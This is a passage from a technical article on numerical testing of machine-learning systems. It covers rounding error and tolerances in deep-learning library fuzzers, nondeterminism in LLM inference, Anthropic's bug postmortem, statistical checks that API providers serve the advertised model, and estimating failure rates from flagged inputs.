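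Now suppose a program receives 0.0001, adds 1, and takes the logarithm. It gets the same wrong answer, but this time the error comes from the program's method. The function $\ln(1 + y)$ has a condition number of about 1 at $y = 0.0001$, so a stable method such as `log1p` gets nearly all seven digits right. The program loses digits when it rounds the sum $1 + y$. Whether an error counts as ill-conditioning or instability therefore depends on what the tester regards as the input.

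The variance formula from the previous section is a clearer case of instability. It returned 0 for the values 9,999 and 10,001, whose variance is 1. A relative change of $\delta$ in each value can change the variance by a relative amount of about $20{,}000\,\delta$, so the condition number is 20,000. A 32-bit rounding error of 0.00000006 in each value could therefore cause an error of about 0.1% in the variance, but the formula's result was off by 100%.

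In a network, the most common operation is a sum of $n$ products $x_i w_i$, for which the bound is roughly

$$\frac{|\text{error}|}{\left|\sum x_i w_i\right|} \;\lesssim\; n u \times \frac{\sum |x_i w_i|}{\left|\sum x_i w_i\right|}$$

Here $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 0.00000006 in the 32-bit format. The factor $nu$ limits the backward error, and the fraction is the condition number, which is large when positive and negative products nearly cancel.

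Suppose 1,000 products have absolute values that add up to 1,000, but the products themselves add up to 10. The condition number is 100, and the error in the sum could reach 0.06. Rounding errors usually cancel in part, so a common rule of thumb replaces $n$ with $\sqrt{n}$, which gives about 0.002. An error of 1 would therefore be far larger than normal for this sum.

A tester can't write out the condition number of a whole network this way, but can estimate it. In 64-bit arithmetic, the tester changes every input value and parameter by a random relative amount of up to $u$, reruns the model, and repeats this perhaps twenty times. If the outputs scatter about as widely as the original error, the model is ill-conditioned at that input. Random changes can miss the worst direction, so a gradient is a useful second test. Ill-conditioning may still be a defect of the model, since a classifier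 isn't much use if changes too small to see greatly alter its output, but better arithmetic at the same precision won't fix it.

The bound can be too loose when a tester is checking a single library function. Duan and colleagues tested TensorFlow's inverse error function, which goes to infinity as its input approaches 1, on the largest 32-bit number below 1. The correct result is about 3.83, but TensorFlow returned infinity. Infinity is the exact answer for an input of 1, the next representable number, so the backward error is no larger than an ordinary rounding error. By the strict definition, the input is ill-conditioned and nothing is wrong with the function. TensorFlow's developers still fixed it, which was reasonable because users expect such a function to treat the stored number as exact, and a more careful formula can compute the right answer from it.

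### The margin rule

As the first section explained, a label can't change if every logit moves by less than half the margin. If the exact margin is $m$ and rounding puts each logit off by at most $e$, the label can therefore change only when

$$2e \ge m$$

The format bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only 8 significant binary digits. Between 4 and 8, the numbers it can represent are 0.03125 apart. Suppose a classifier's exact logits are 7.42 for "cat" and 7.40 for "dog". In bfloat16, both round to 7.40625. The label then depends on how the software breaks ties, and many libraries choose whichever label comes first in the list. If that is "dog", the answer changes even though every step worked as designed. This is consistent with the rule, since $e$ is at most half the spacing, 0.015625, and $2e = 0.03125$ is more than the margin of 0.02.

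If the logits are 9.1 and 4.0, the margin is 5.1, and each logit would have to move 2.55 toward the other to produce a tie. Storing a number between 8 and 16 in bfloat16 causes an error of at most 0.03125, about an eightieth of that, so a label change here must have a cause other than the rounding of the stored logits.

The cause could still be rounding in earlier layers, because a network that computes in bfloat16 rounds at every layer and the errors can build up. The tester should therefore measure $e$ on the final logits by comparing ordinary runs with higher-precision runs on a few hundred normal inputs.

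The estimate of $e$ must not come from the two runs being compared. A label changes only if some logit moves by at least half the first run's margin, so an $e$ estimated from those runs would always satisfy the rule, even if a serious bug caused the change. The margin should also come from the reference run. If the tester has only the margin from one of the inaccurate runs, the condition for a possible change becomes $4e \ge m$, because both runs may be off by $e$.

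### Tolerances in use

Tools that test deep learning libraries make thousands of comparisons, so they first check each one against a fixed tolerance. These tolerances vary between tools more than one might expect.

FlashFuzz, the tool described by Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, runs single PyTorch and TensorFlow functions on a CPU and a GPU. It uses a relative tolerance of 0.01 and an absolute tolerance of 0.001. Yang and colleagues' tool, FUEL, compares ordinary and compiled models, and accepts two numbers $a$ and $b$ if

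$$|a - b| \le 0.001 + 0.001\,|b|$$

OATest (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*) compares a model's outputs under different compiler optimisations or on different hardware. It reports a failure if any two corresponding outputs differ by more than 0.001. Shen and colleagues chose this limit to allow for rounding errors that accumulate over many layers, and the developers of the compiler TVM use the same limit in their own tests. XAMT also uses an absolute tolerance of 0.001, after comparing NaNs and infinities.

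The table shows the difference that each tool accepts for three sizes of output, assuming that FlashFuzz adds its two tolerances as FUEL does.

| | Output near 0.0001 | Output near 1 | Output near 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OATest and XAMT | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| FUEL | 0.001 | 0.002 | 100 |
| FlashFuzz | 0.001 | 0.011 | 1,000 |
| Gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers | 0.000000000007 | 0.0000001 | 0.008 |

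For an output of 0.0001, all four tools would accept 0 or a result with the wrong sign. For an output of 100,000, OATest and XAMT reject a difference of one rounding step, while FlashFuzz accepts an error of 1%.

The exact tolerance matters little for faults that produce very large errors. Duan and colleagues replayed their 68 output disagreements at three tolerances. All 68 remained at 0.0001 and 0.001, and 60 remained at 0.01. Because they had found these cases at 0.001, the count could not have risen at 0.0001, but a new search at that tolerance might have produced many more alarms, real or false.

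### How many reported differences were faults

Developers confirmed most of the reports on which they reached a decision.

| Tool | Reports | Confirmed | Rejected, duplicate or other | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashFuzz | 47 | 41 | 5 | 1 |
| FUEL | 104 | 93 | 5 | 6 |
| OATest | 56 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| XAMT | 72 | 25 | 6 | 41 |

Developers rejected five of FUEL's reports, all because the numerical difference was too small, and advised a looser tolerance, which Yang and colleagues then adopted. They also rejected four of FlashFuzz's reports, some because the difference between CPU and GPU results was acceptable and others because the behaviour matched the documentation.

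These figures overstate how reliable a numerical difference is as evidence of a bug. Many of the confirmed bugs are crashes, which can be detected without a numerical tolerance. Of OATest's 42 confirmed bugs, 36 were crashes and only 6 were inconsistent outputs. XAMT's reports are a better test of output comparison, since 68 of the 72 concern differing outputs, but developers have yet to confirm or reject more than half of them.

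The researchers had also removed most false alarms before reporting anything. Qin and colleagues reran each failing input, added debugging output, and reproduced the problem through the library's normal Python interface. Duan and colleagues kept 72 of the 109 candidates found by XAMT's search.

An earlier stage of XAMT gives a better idea of what unfiltered differences are like. Before searching for bugs, the tool ran each pair of supposedly equivalent functions on one ordinary input to check that they matched. In 184 pairs, both functions ran but their outputs differed. The researchers examined all 184 and found no case with enough evidence of a bug. The functions did different jobs, accepted different inputs or had different default settings, or their outputs differed by an acceptable amount. Leaving out this stage raised the number of raw candidates from 16.1 to 25.4 per 100 groups of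 functions.

Two older studies also found that many differences were harmless. In *Audee*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2020) ran the same networks in four libraries and looked for inputs that got different labels. They traced the disagreements to 151 distinct combinations of a layer and its settings. Bugs caused 68 of these, and legitimate differences in implementation caused the other 83. For example, when a picture needs an odd number of extra rows or columns around its edge, TensorFlow puts more on one side, while Theano pads both sides equally. The 68 combinations presumably came from only a few bugs, since the paper lists just five distinct ones that produced inconsistent outputs.

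Audee separates rounding from other causes by looking for the layer at which the two libraries diverge. Let $\delta$ be the average difference between the libraries' outputs at a layer, and $\delta_{\text{prev}}$ the largest such difference among the layers that feed into it. The change rate is

$$R = \frac{\delta - \delta_{\text{prev}}}{\delta_{\text{prev}} + 10^{-7}}$$

Audee treats a rate above 1,000 as suspicious and one below 2 as probably due to rounding. In one network, the rate at a convolution layer was about 2 million, and changing the layer's padding setting reduced it to 0.4. The researchers examined 20 label changes that this filter had excluded and attributed all of them to rounding.

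However, the filter doesn't distinguish near ties from ill-conditioned inputs. A rate of 1.9 means the difference nearly triples at that layer. Ten such layers in a row would multiply the difference by about 42,000 without any one layer looking suspicious. Testers who use this method should therefore also check the margin.

*Generation-based Differential Fuzzing for Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) compared four earlier tools, including Audee, and found false-alarm rates of up to 58%. Most came from differences in implementation, such as in how libraries set initial values or arrange data. The study's tool, Gandalf, uses 15 rules to translate a model into an equivalent one for another library. Its false-alarm rate was 3.1%. The researchers reported 49 new bugs, and developers confirmed most of them.

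The two studies define a false alarm differently. In Audee, Guo and colleagues set rounding differences aside as harmless. The Gandalf study counts "precision bugs" as real, and these make up most of what the tool found. Some of them might be false alarms by Audee's standard, so Gandalf's 3.1% can't be compared directly with Audee's figures. In FUTURE, Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating a difference between libraries as only a potential bug until developers confirm it.

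### Why one fixed tolerance fails

The right tolerance depends first on the operation. Copying, reshaping and taking a maximum involve no rounding, so any difference is suspicious. An exponential magnifies differences in its inputs. For inputs of 10 and 10.001, the results differ by about 22. A softmax shrinks differences, since its outputs can't exceed 1, so a tolerance of 0.001 could hide a complete change in the probability of an unlikely label. A numerical tolerance makes no sense for an operation that returns positions in a list, such as sorting, because two nearly equal values may swap places and the returned positions can then differ by thousands.

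Rounding error also grows with layer size. In the earlier example, 1,000 products could easily produce an error of 0.002, twice the limit in OATest and XAMT. With ten times as many products of the same typical size, the rule of thumb gives an error about 32 times as large. A single tolerance may therefore flag large layers constantly or hide real faults in small ones. Guo and colleagues made a similar point about depth, noting that no single threshold works for all layers because differences in earlier layers carry into later ones.

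The size of a rounding step also depends on the number format. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000001 apart in the 32-bit format, 0.001 in half precision and 0.008 in bfloat16. FUEL's tolerance near 1 is 0.002, which is thousands of rounding steps in 32-bit arithmetic but less than one step in bfloat16.

Library developers face the same difficulty with their own tests. *Predoo* (2021) applies a tool that searches for inputs with the largest rounding error to seven TensorFlow operations. The tool found errors larger than the thresholds in TensorFlow's test scripts. This is good evidence that thresholds based on a few ordinary inputs don't cover all inputs, but weaker evidence of faulty code, because a search for large errors tends towards ill-conditioned inputs, where even a stable method has large errors.

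Testers can set a better tolerance by measuring rounding error. For each operation, size and precision, the tester runs a few hundred ordinary inputs, compares the results with a higher-precision reference, and divides each error by the error expected from rounding. For a sum of products, the expected error is about $\sqrt{n}\,u \sum |x_i w_i|$. Most of these ratios should be below 1, whatever the size or precision, so one limit on the ratio can replace many separate tolerances. A limit of 10, for example, leaves room for unlucky inputs.

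The tester should then plant a small fault, such as leaving out one product in a thousand, to see whether the error exceeds the limit. In the 32-bit example, leaving out a typical product causes an error of about 1, roughly 500 times what rounding should produce. If the same sum ran entirely in bfloat16, the rule of thumb would allow an error of more than 100, so the test would miss the fault. Changing the tolerance can't fix this, so the tester has to look for such a fault at higher precision.

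## Running one model at different precisions and on different systems

The same question arises for whole models after training, when a company stores them in fewer bits, moves them to other chips or lets another company serve them. The tester keeps the input fixed and changes only the execution, so the correct answer can't change, as it might if the input were altered. But two correct systems often give different outputs, so the tester has to know how much variation is normal.

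### Cutting weights from 32 to 16 bits

Developers often store a network's weights, the parameters that multiply its inputs, in fewer bits to save memory and energy. This process, called quantization, rounds each weight, so the new network computes a slightly different function.

Xie and colleagues reduced 1%, 50% or all of the weights in seven image classifiers from 32 to 16 bits, then counted how many of DeepHunter's tests exposed a difference between the original and reduced-precision models. For 1% and 50%, they chose the weights at random five times and averaged the counts. The table shows the results for tests guided by top-k coverage.

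| Network | 1% of weights | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 18 | 75 | 82 |
| LeNet-4 | 11 | 33 | 31 |
| LeNet-5 | 13 | 51 | 53 |
| ResNet-20 | 6 | 44 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 11 | 39 | 38 |
| MobileNet | 84 | 1,198 | 1,113 |
| ResNet-50 | 22 | 58,796 | 58,747 |

It seems odd that LeNet-4 had fewer disagreements with all its weights converted (31) than with half of them converted (33). Xie and colleagues suggest that the errors from rounding more weights may partly cancel. The drop could easily be chance, but in most of the networks, converting twice as many weights hardly changed the count. One possible reason, which the paper does not give, is that the conversion cut off the extra digits and so moved each converted weight slightly towards zero. If all the weights shrink by a similar proportion, the logits shrink roughly together and keep their order, whereas shrinking only half the weights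 changes the logits less evenly.

The jump in ResNet-50 is much harder to explain by rounding. If the rounding errors are independent, converting 50 times as many weights should make the total error about $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ times as large, and the number of changed labels should grow by a similar factor. The other six counts rose by a factor of 3 to 14, while ResNet-50's rose by a factor of about 2,700. ResNet-50's count then stayed almost the same between 50% and 100% for all six coverage measures, which suggests that something failed all at once.

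Xie and colleagues don't explain the jump. One possible explanation is that the network contains a few weights that the 16-bit format can't hold, such as numbers above 65,504 in half precision. If there were ten, a random 1% of the network's weights would include none of them about 90% of the time, while a random half would almost always include at least one. But a network broken in this way would probably mislabel ordinary photographs too, and Xie and colleagues report that the original seeds exposed no errors. The jump could therefore also come from a mistake in how the experiment converted the network or compared the results.

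The 58,796 disagreements may well have a single cause, so a tester who sees such a jump should look for infinities among the converted weights, then check whether the converted network assigns one label to most inputs.

### Why the most probable word can change

A language model's answers can vary even under greedy sampling. Thinking Machines found that, contrary to a common explanation, the main cause is not that graphics chips add up the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish. The routines that language models use to generate text normally add in a fixed order, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time.

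The order of addition depends on the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each part of the chip can compute whole sums. Some parts would sit idle if the batch is small, so the software may split each sum among several parts and combine the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Users can't control how many other people are sending requests, so the calculations for the same prompt may be rounded differently each time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also treats batch size as the source of variation when a model runs on a single chip.

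In one of Thinking Machines' examples, computing a row of a matrix product alone, instead of together with 2,047 others, changed an output by 1,669. The example is ill-conditioned because each output is a sum of 4,096 products that nearly cancel. The products' absolute values add up to about 2 billion, so the change is less than a millionth of that total.

In a language model, such a difference can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy sampling. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. Both birthplaces are correct, so a test that required identical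 text would have reported a false error.

### How far scores and answers vary

Differences in wording matter more when they change a benchmark score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models on mathematics and programming problems in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, under greedy sampling.

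| Model and test | bfloat16 | Half precision | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 points amount to only about three problems, because AIME 2024 has just 30. But a researcher comparing two models on this test could easily mistake a change of hardware for an improvement. The DeepSeek model also writes out long chains of reasoning, which give it many chances to diverge. On MATH500, more than 90% of its answers diverged in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. Its accuracy nevertheless varied by only about one point, so for most problems the diverging answers must have been either all right or all wrong.

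The shifts in probability can be fairly large. At one point where the outputs diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

Averaging over many sampled answers reduces the variation between set-ups. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers at random for each AIME problem, the average accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.9 points across six set-ups for every model and number format. They recommend averaging several random runs and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run.

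*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* explains why divergence is so common in bfloat16. It measured the margin at 2.6 million positions in the output of three models and found it was below 0.1 at about 1% of them and below 0.001 at about 0.01%. Moving between types of chip in bfloat16 changed the margin by a median of 0.063.

From these figures we can estimate how often whole answers diverge. Let $p$ be the probability that a given token changes and $L$ the length of the answer in tokens. Then

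$$P(\text{answers diverge}) = 1 - (1 - p)^L$$

A shift can change a token only if it is larger than the margin, and about half of such shifts widen the margin and leave the token unchanged. If about 0.63% of margins are below 0.063, the probability $p$ that a given token changes is about 0.003, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 96% chance of diverging. With LayerCast, which computes in 32-bit arithmetic, the median shift between two of the chips was only 0.000018, which lowers that chance to about 0.09%.

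In bfloat16, between 31% and 100% of problems got different answers on at least two of the three chips, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with at most 0.51% with LayerCast. Making the shift ten times smaller makes changed tokens about ten times rarer, but no amount of extra precision rules them out while the order of addition still varies.

### The cost of repeatable output

Thinking Machines removed the effect of batch size by making every routine add in the same order whatever the batch. For example, the software may normally split a sum over 1,000 stored entries into four groups of 250, but use a different number of groups when the load changes. The new version always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 in the last group. With this fix, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but generation was slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers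 by default, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. The fix doesn't make different types of chip produce identical results.

Using 32-bit arithmetic throughout makes most answers agree across chips, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits one layer at a time, just before using them. It needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged in their tests. But the chip still has to read a 32-bit copy of each weight, which slows it down.

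ReproFuse, the tool in *Accelerating the Mitigation*, avoids that copy by converting the weights during the multiplication. It also chooses the order of addition from the shapes of the matrices alone, so every chip performs the same steps. The matrix products were identical to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia chip, and ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. Answers agreed across all three chips in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the outputs for one problem diverged at an exact tie, because ReproFuse does not control the order of addition in the attention layers.

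The same paper describes two other methods from 2026. LLM-42 generates text with ordinary fast arithmetic, periodically checks it against a repeatable calculation, and goes back if they differ. It runs these checks only for requests that need repeatable output, and it works only within one type of chip. Hawkeye imitates the arithmetic of a particular graphics chip on an ordinary processor, and is about ten times slower.

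Testers who use 32-bit arithmetic as a reference should check that the hardware is actually using it, because modern Nvidia chips typically round the inputs of a "32-bit" multiplication to about the precision of a 16-bit format unless the software turns this off.

The prompt can also change without anyone noticing. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the model's input changed when experiments ran past midnight. In a comparison between chips that otherwise showed no divergence, this made up to 37.6% of problems appear to diverge. Recording the exact tokens sent to the model would reveal this mistake.

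### Three faults at Anthropic

These normal differences can mask real faults. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three overlapping bugs that had made its Claude models worse for some users over the previous weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, and the bugs affected them differently.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company spread requests among its servers then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Their later messages tended to go to the same servers, so some users had persistently bad results while others noticed nothing.

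The second bug came from a faulty setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third began with mismatched precision. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some later steps to 32-bit arithmetic to make them faster. The most probable token could then differ from one step to another, and sometimes it disappeared from the choices. For example, suppose one step computes the highest probability as 0.401 in 32 bits, while another has it stored in bfloat16 as about 0.4004. A filter that keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.401 would remove the most probable token.

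Anthropic had noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a worse bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. The operation is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable of them, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model settings. The bug appeared or not depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact version of the operation and moved some other steps to 32-bit arithmetic, which slightly reduced efficiency.

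Anthropic's evaluations missed the three bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still be right. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Noise can hide such a bug. A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, while a fault in 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so engineers couldn't easily trace user complaints to one cause.

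Comparing the exact and approximate operations directly would have been a more sensitive test for the third bug. The tester could give both operations the same probabilities at many batch sizes and require them to return the same top token, except in an exact tie. The test needs no numerical tolerance, but it would have to run in the same configuration as the live service, because turning on debugging tools could make the bug disappear.

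### Checking a provider by repeating its random choices

Customers who use a model through another company's service have less information for testing, since they usually see only the model's text. The provider may have quantized the model to save money or set it up incorrectly. For example, when some companies served the open model Kimi K2, its use of external tools was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version.

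*DiFR* checks a provider by repeating its random choices. Many servers sample a token by adding a random number to each logit and picking the token with the largest total. A formula generates these random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce them. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the provider's finished text, adds the same random numbers to the logits, and sees which token should have been picked at each position. This is faster than generating the text again because the model can process all the positions at once.

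If the verifier and provider chose the same token, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the gap between the verifier's winning total and the total for the provider's token. Suppose the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 2 and 1, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 1.4. Adding them gives totals of 2.1 and 2.4, so "dog" should win. If the provider returned "cat", the score is 0.3. Rounding can easily cause small gaps but rarely causes large ones, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

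The table shows how well this method separated honest from altered versions of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The scores count only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The "cache" holds values the model has computed for earlier tokens.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
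|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's main figure for 4-bit weights is above 0.999 at 300 tokens, but it includes thresholds that allow any number of false alarms. Limiting false alarms to 1% reduces it to 0.977. The last column shows a failure to detect a raised temperature, which makes sampling slightly more random, because it changed the scores less than honest systems normally differ from one another. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change when the verifier used the same kind of chip and software as the provider.

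A variant of the method compares compressed copies of the network's internal values. With 4-bit weights, it separated the two versions of the model almost perfectly after four tokens. However, the provider has to record and send these values, and they only show that the model could have processed the text, not that the provider sampled it properly.

The hardest decision is which systems an honest provider may use. One widely used program for running models was supposed to run the same model as the reference, but its results differed from the reference about as much as those from an 8-bit cache. The researchers left it out of their main baseline for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Including it would have made a real 8-bit cache harder to detect, but excluding it means that an honest provider using that program might fail the test. The choice depends on how much variation the customer will accept, so statistics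 can't settle it.

The researchers also checked five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, using greedy sampling so that they didn't need the providers' seeds. One service was close to the bfloat16 reference, and another was close to an 8-bit version, as it had advertised. The other three differed more. Two of those used an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably accounted for much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a service departs from the reference, but not that its answers are worse. A low score doesn't prove that a service always runs the full model, since a dishonest provider could run it for greedy requests and use a cheaper one for everything else.

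### Comparing distributions of text

A verifier without the model's weights or the provider's seed can compare samples of text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects answers to the same prompts from a service and a trusted reference, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

Their best test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. Let $S_{RR}$ be the average similarity between two reference answers, $S_{AA}$ between two answers from the service, and $S_{RA}$ between one of each. The distance is

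$$S_{RR} + S_{AA} - 2S_{RA}$$

If pairs of reference answers match at 12% of positions, pairs of the service's answers at 14%, and mixed pairs at only 10%, the distance is $0.12 + 0.14 - 0.20 = 0.06$. The distance should be close to 0 if the two distributions are identical. To see how large a distance could arise by chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two groups and recompute the distance.

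In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking (hiding a statistical signal in the text) with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at distinguishing half precision from 32-bit arithmetic, but this arguably matters little because many customers would accept either. It always detected swaps between unrelated models, but missed about a quarter of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

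Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, accepting either 32-bit or half precision as genuine. They flagged 11 services, although fewer than one false alarm would be expected at the test's rate of 1% per service. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. But distance from the reference was only a moderate guide to quality. It explained about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed on a programming test.

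*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known commercial models. It tested eight combinations of service and model across three services, using the official models' answers as the reference. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both failed the test on two benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of science questions. Both versions also deviated from the official models under a second method, which is meant to identify a model from its characteristic answers.

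Agreement between the two methods makes a chance result less likely. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, one in 20 tests of a genuine service would fail. The paper also warns that a pass does not prove the service is genuine, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A service could pass on familiar benchmark questions and send other requests to a cheaper model. A tester should therefore use prompts that look like ordinary traffic and repeat the test without warning.

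## From flagged inputs to a reported failure rate

A test that compares outputs produces a list of flags, or cases where the outputs differed. The number of flags is a poor measure of how often the model fails. To get a usable failure rate, the tester has to reproduce the flags, remove near duplicates, have people label a random sample, and group the failures by likely cause.

### Why raw counts mislead

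In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) ran a modified version of DeepHunter on four image classifiers. They tried 21 configurations on each, combining three rules for choosing the next seed with seven coverage measures. They started from every test image the model classified correctly.

| Pictures | Seeds | Flagged variants | Flagged variants per seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9,860 | 163,327 | 17 |
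| House numbers | 24,166 | 261,509 | 11 |
| Traffic signs | 12,593 | 190,984 | 15 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 7,400 | 923,289 | 125 |

These totals probably combine several of the 21 runs on each dataset. Some seeds must have far more flags than the average, because all the CIFAR-100 flags from one of the three rules came from about 10% of the seeds.

A longer run or looser limits on how much the inputs may change would raise the number of flagged inputs even if the model stayed the same. Vekariya and colleagues dropped DeepHunter's pixel limits and allowed changes such as fog, rain and blur, so their counts are not comparable with DeepHunter's.

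A better measure is the share of seeds with at least one valid failure, because a seed then counts once whether it has one flagged variant or 500. But this share still depends on how hard the tester tries. If each change to a seed has a probability $q$ of causing a failure, independently of the others, the probability that $k$ changes cause at least one is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With $q = 0.01$, ten changes per seed expose about 10% of the seeds, and 100 changes per seed expose about 63%. The share of seeds exposed therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of changes per seed and the limits on those changes.

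Each seed should also get the same number of changes. In *FuzzInsight*, the average share of seeds that led to a flag was 7% with TensorFuzz's selection rule, 65% with DeepHunter's, and 78% with a new rule that limits how often the tool returns to the same seed. The models were the same, so these differences come from how the tool divided the changes among seeds.

Test runs with the same limit on rounds can take very different amounts of time. Each run in *FuzzInsight* had up to 15,000 rounds, which took about two hours on average with the fastest coverage measure and more than 52 hours with the slowest.

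### Reproducing flags and removing near duplicates

The tester should first reload each flagged input from its saved file and rerun the model on both the input and its seed, because some flags will disappear. In *FuzzInsight*, the model had misclassified every flagged picture, so the same model's accuracy on those pictures should be 0%. Before retraining, Vekariya and colleagues measured an accuracy of 2.8% on average and 7.1% on house numbers.

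A flag may disappear when a saved input is tested again because ordinary image files store pixels as whole numbers. If a change moved a pixel from 120 to 120.4, saving the image restores it to 120. The tester should save the exact values, along with the seed, the list of changes, and the versions of the model and software. If the flag still appears in some runs but not others, the tester should run the checks for rounding and near ties.

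The easiest way to find near duplicates is to group the flagged inputs by original seed and wrong label. The tester can then keep only the input with the mildest change in each group, since it is the most likely to be valid. For example, 500 foggy versions of one stop sign, all classified as a speed limit, become a single case.

Different seeds can also be near duplicates, such as neighbouring frames of a video. The tester can find them by using a pretrained network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and looking at the pairs with the most similar features. There is no standard cut-off for similarity, so the tester has to choose one by looking at pairs on either side of it.

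### Estimating how many flags are valid

Suppose a tester makes 100 changed copies of each of 1,000 unlabelled pictures, and the test flags 5,000 of the resulting 100,000 pairs. People then examine 100 of the flagged pairs, chosen at random, and judge 62 of them valid, meaning that the change did not alter the picture's correct label.

The best single estimate is that 62% of all the flags are valid, but another sample of 100 would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, is

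$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share in the sample (0.62), $n$ is the sample size (100), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 52% to 71%. Applied to 5,000 flags, this is roughly 2,600 to 3,550 valid ones, with 3,100 as the single estimate. Labelling 400 flags instead of 100 would roughly halve the width, to between 57% and 67% if the share stayed the same.

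The sample has to be random. The first 100 flags on the list may all come from a handful of seeds, and the 100 most striking ones are more likely to be invalid. The people judging the sampled inputs should not see the model's answers, which could influence their own.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for judges being wrong or unsure. If the judges were unsure about 10 of the 38 flags they did not accept, the tester should also report the result with those 10 counted as valid, which is 72%.

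The estimate of 3,100 counts variants, so the tester must sample seeds to estimate the share of seeds with a valid failure. Suppose the 5,000 flags come from 240 of the 1,000 seeds. The tester picks 100 of these 240 at random, and people look through each seed's flagged variants, mildest first, until they find a valid one. If they find one for 70 of the 100 seeds, the interval is 60% to 78%. That is 145 to 187 of the 240 seeds, or about 14% to 19% of the original 1,000. If people stop after a few variants per seed, the result is only a lower estimate.

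### Errors among the unflagged inputs

Even labeling every flagged pair would not reveal the errors that the test missed. In this example, the seeds have no labels, so the 95,000 unflagged pairs may include stable errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer twice.

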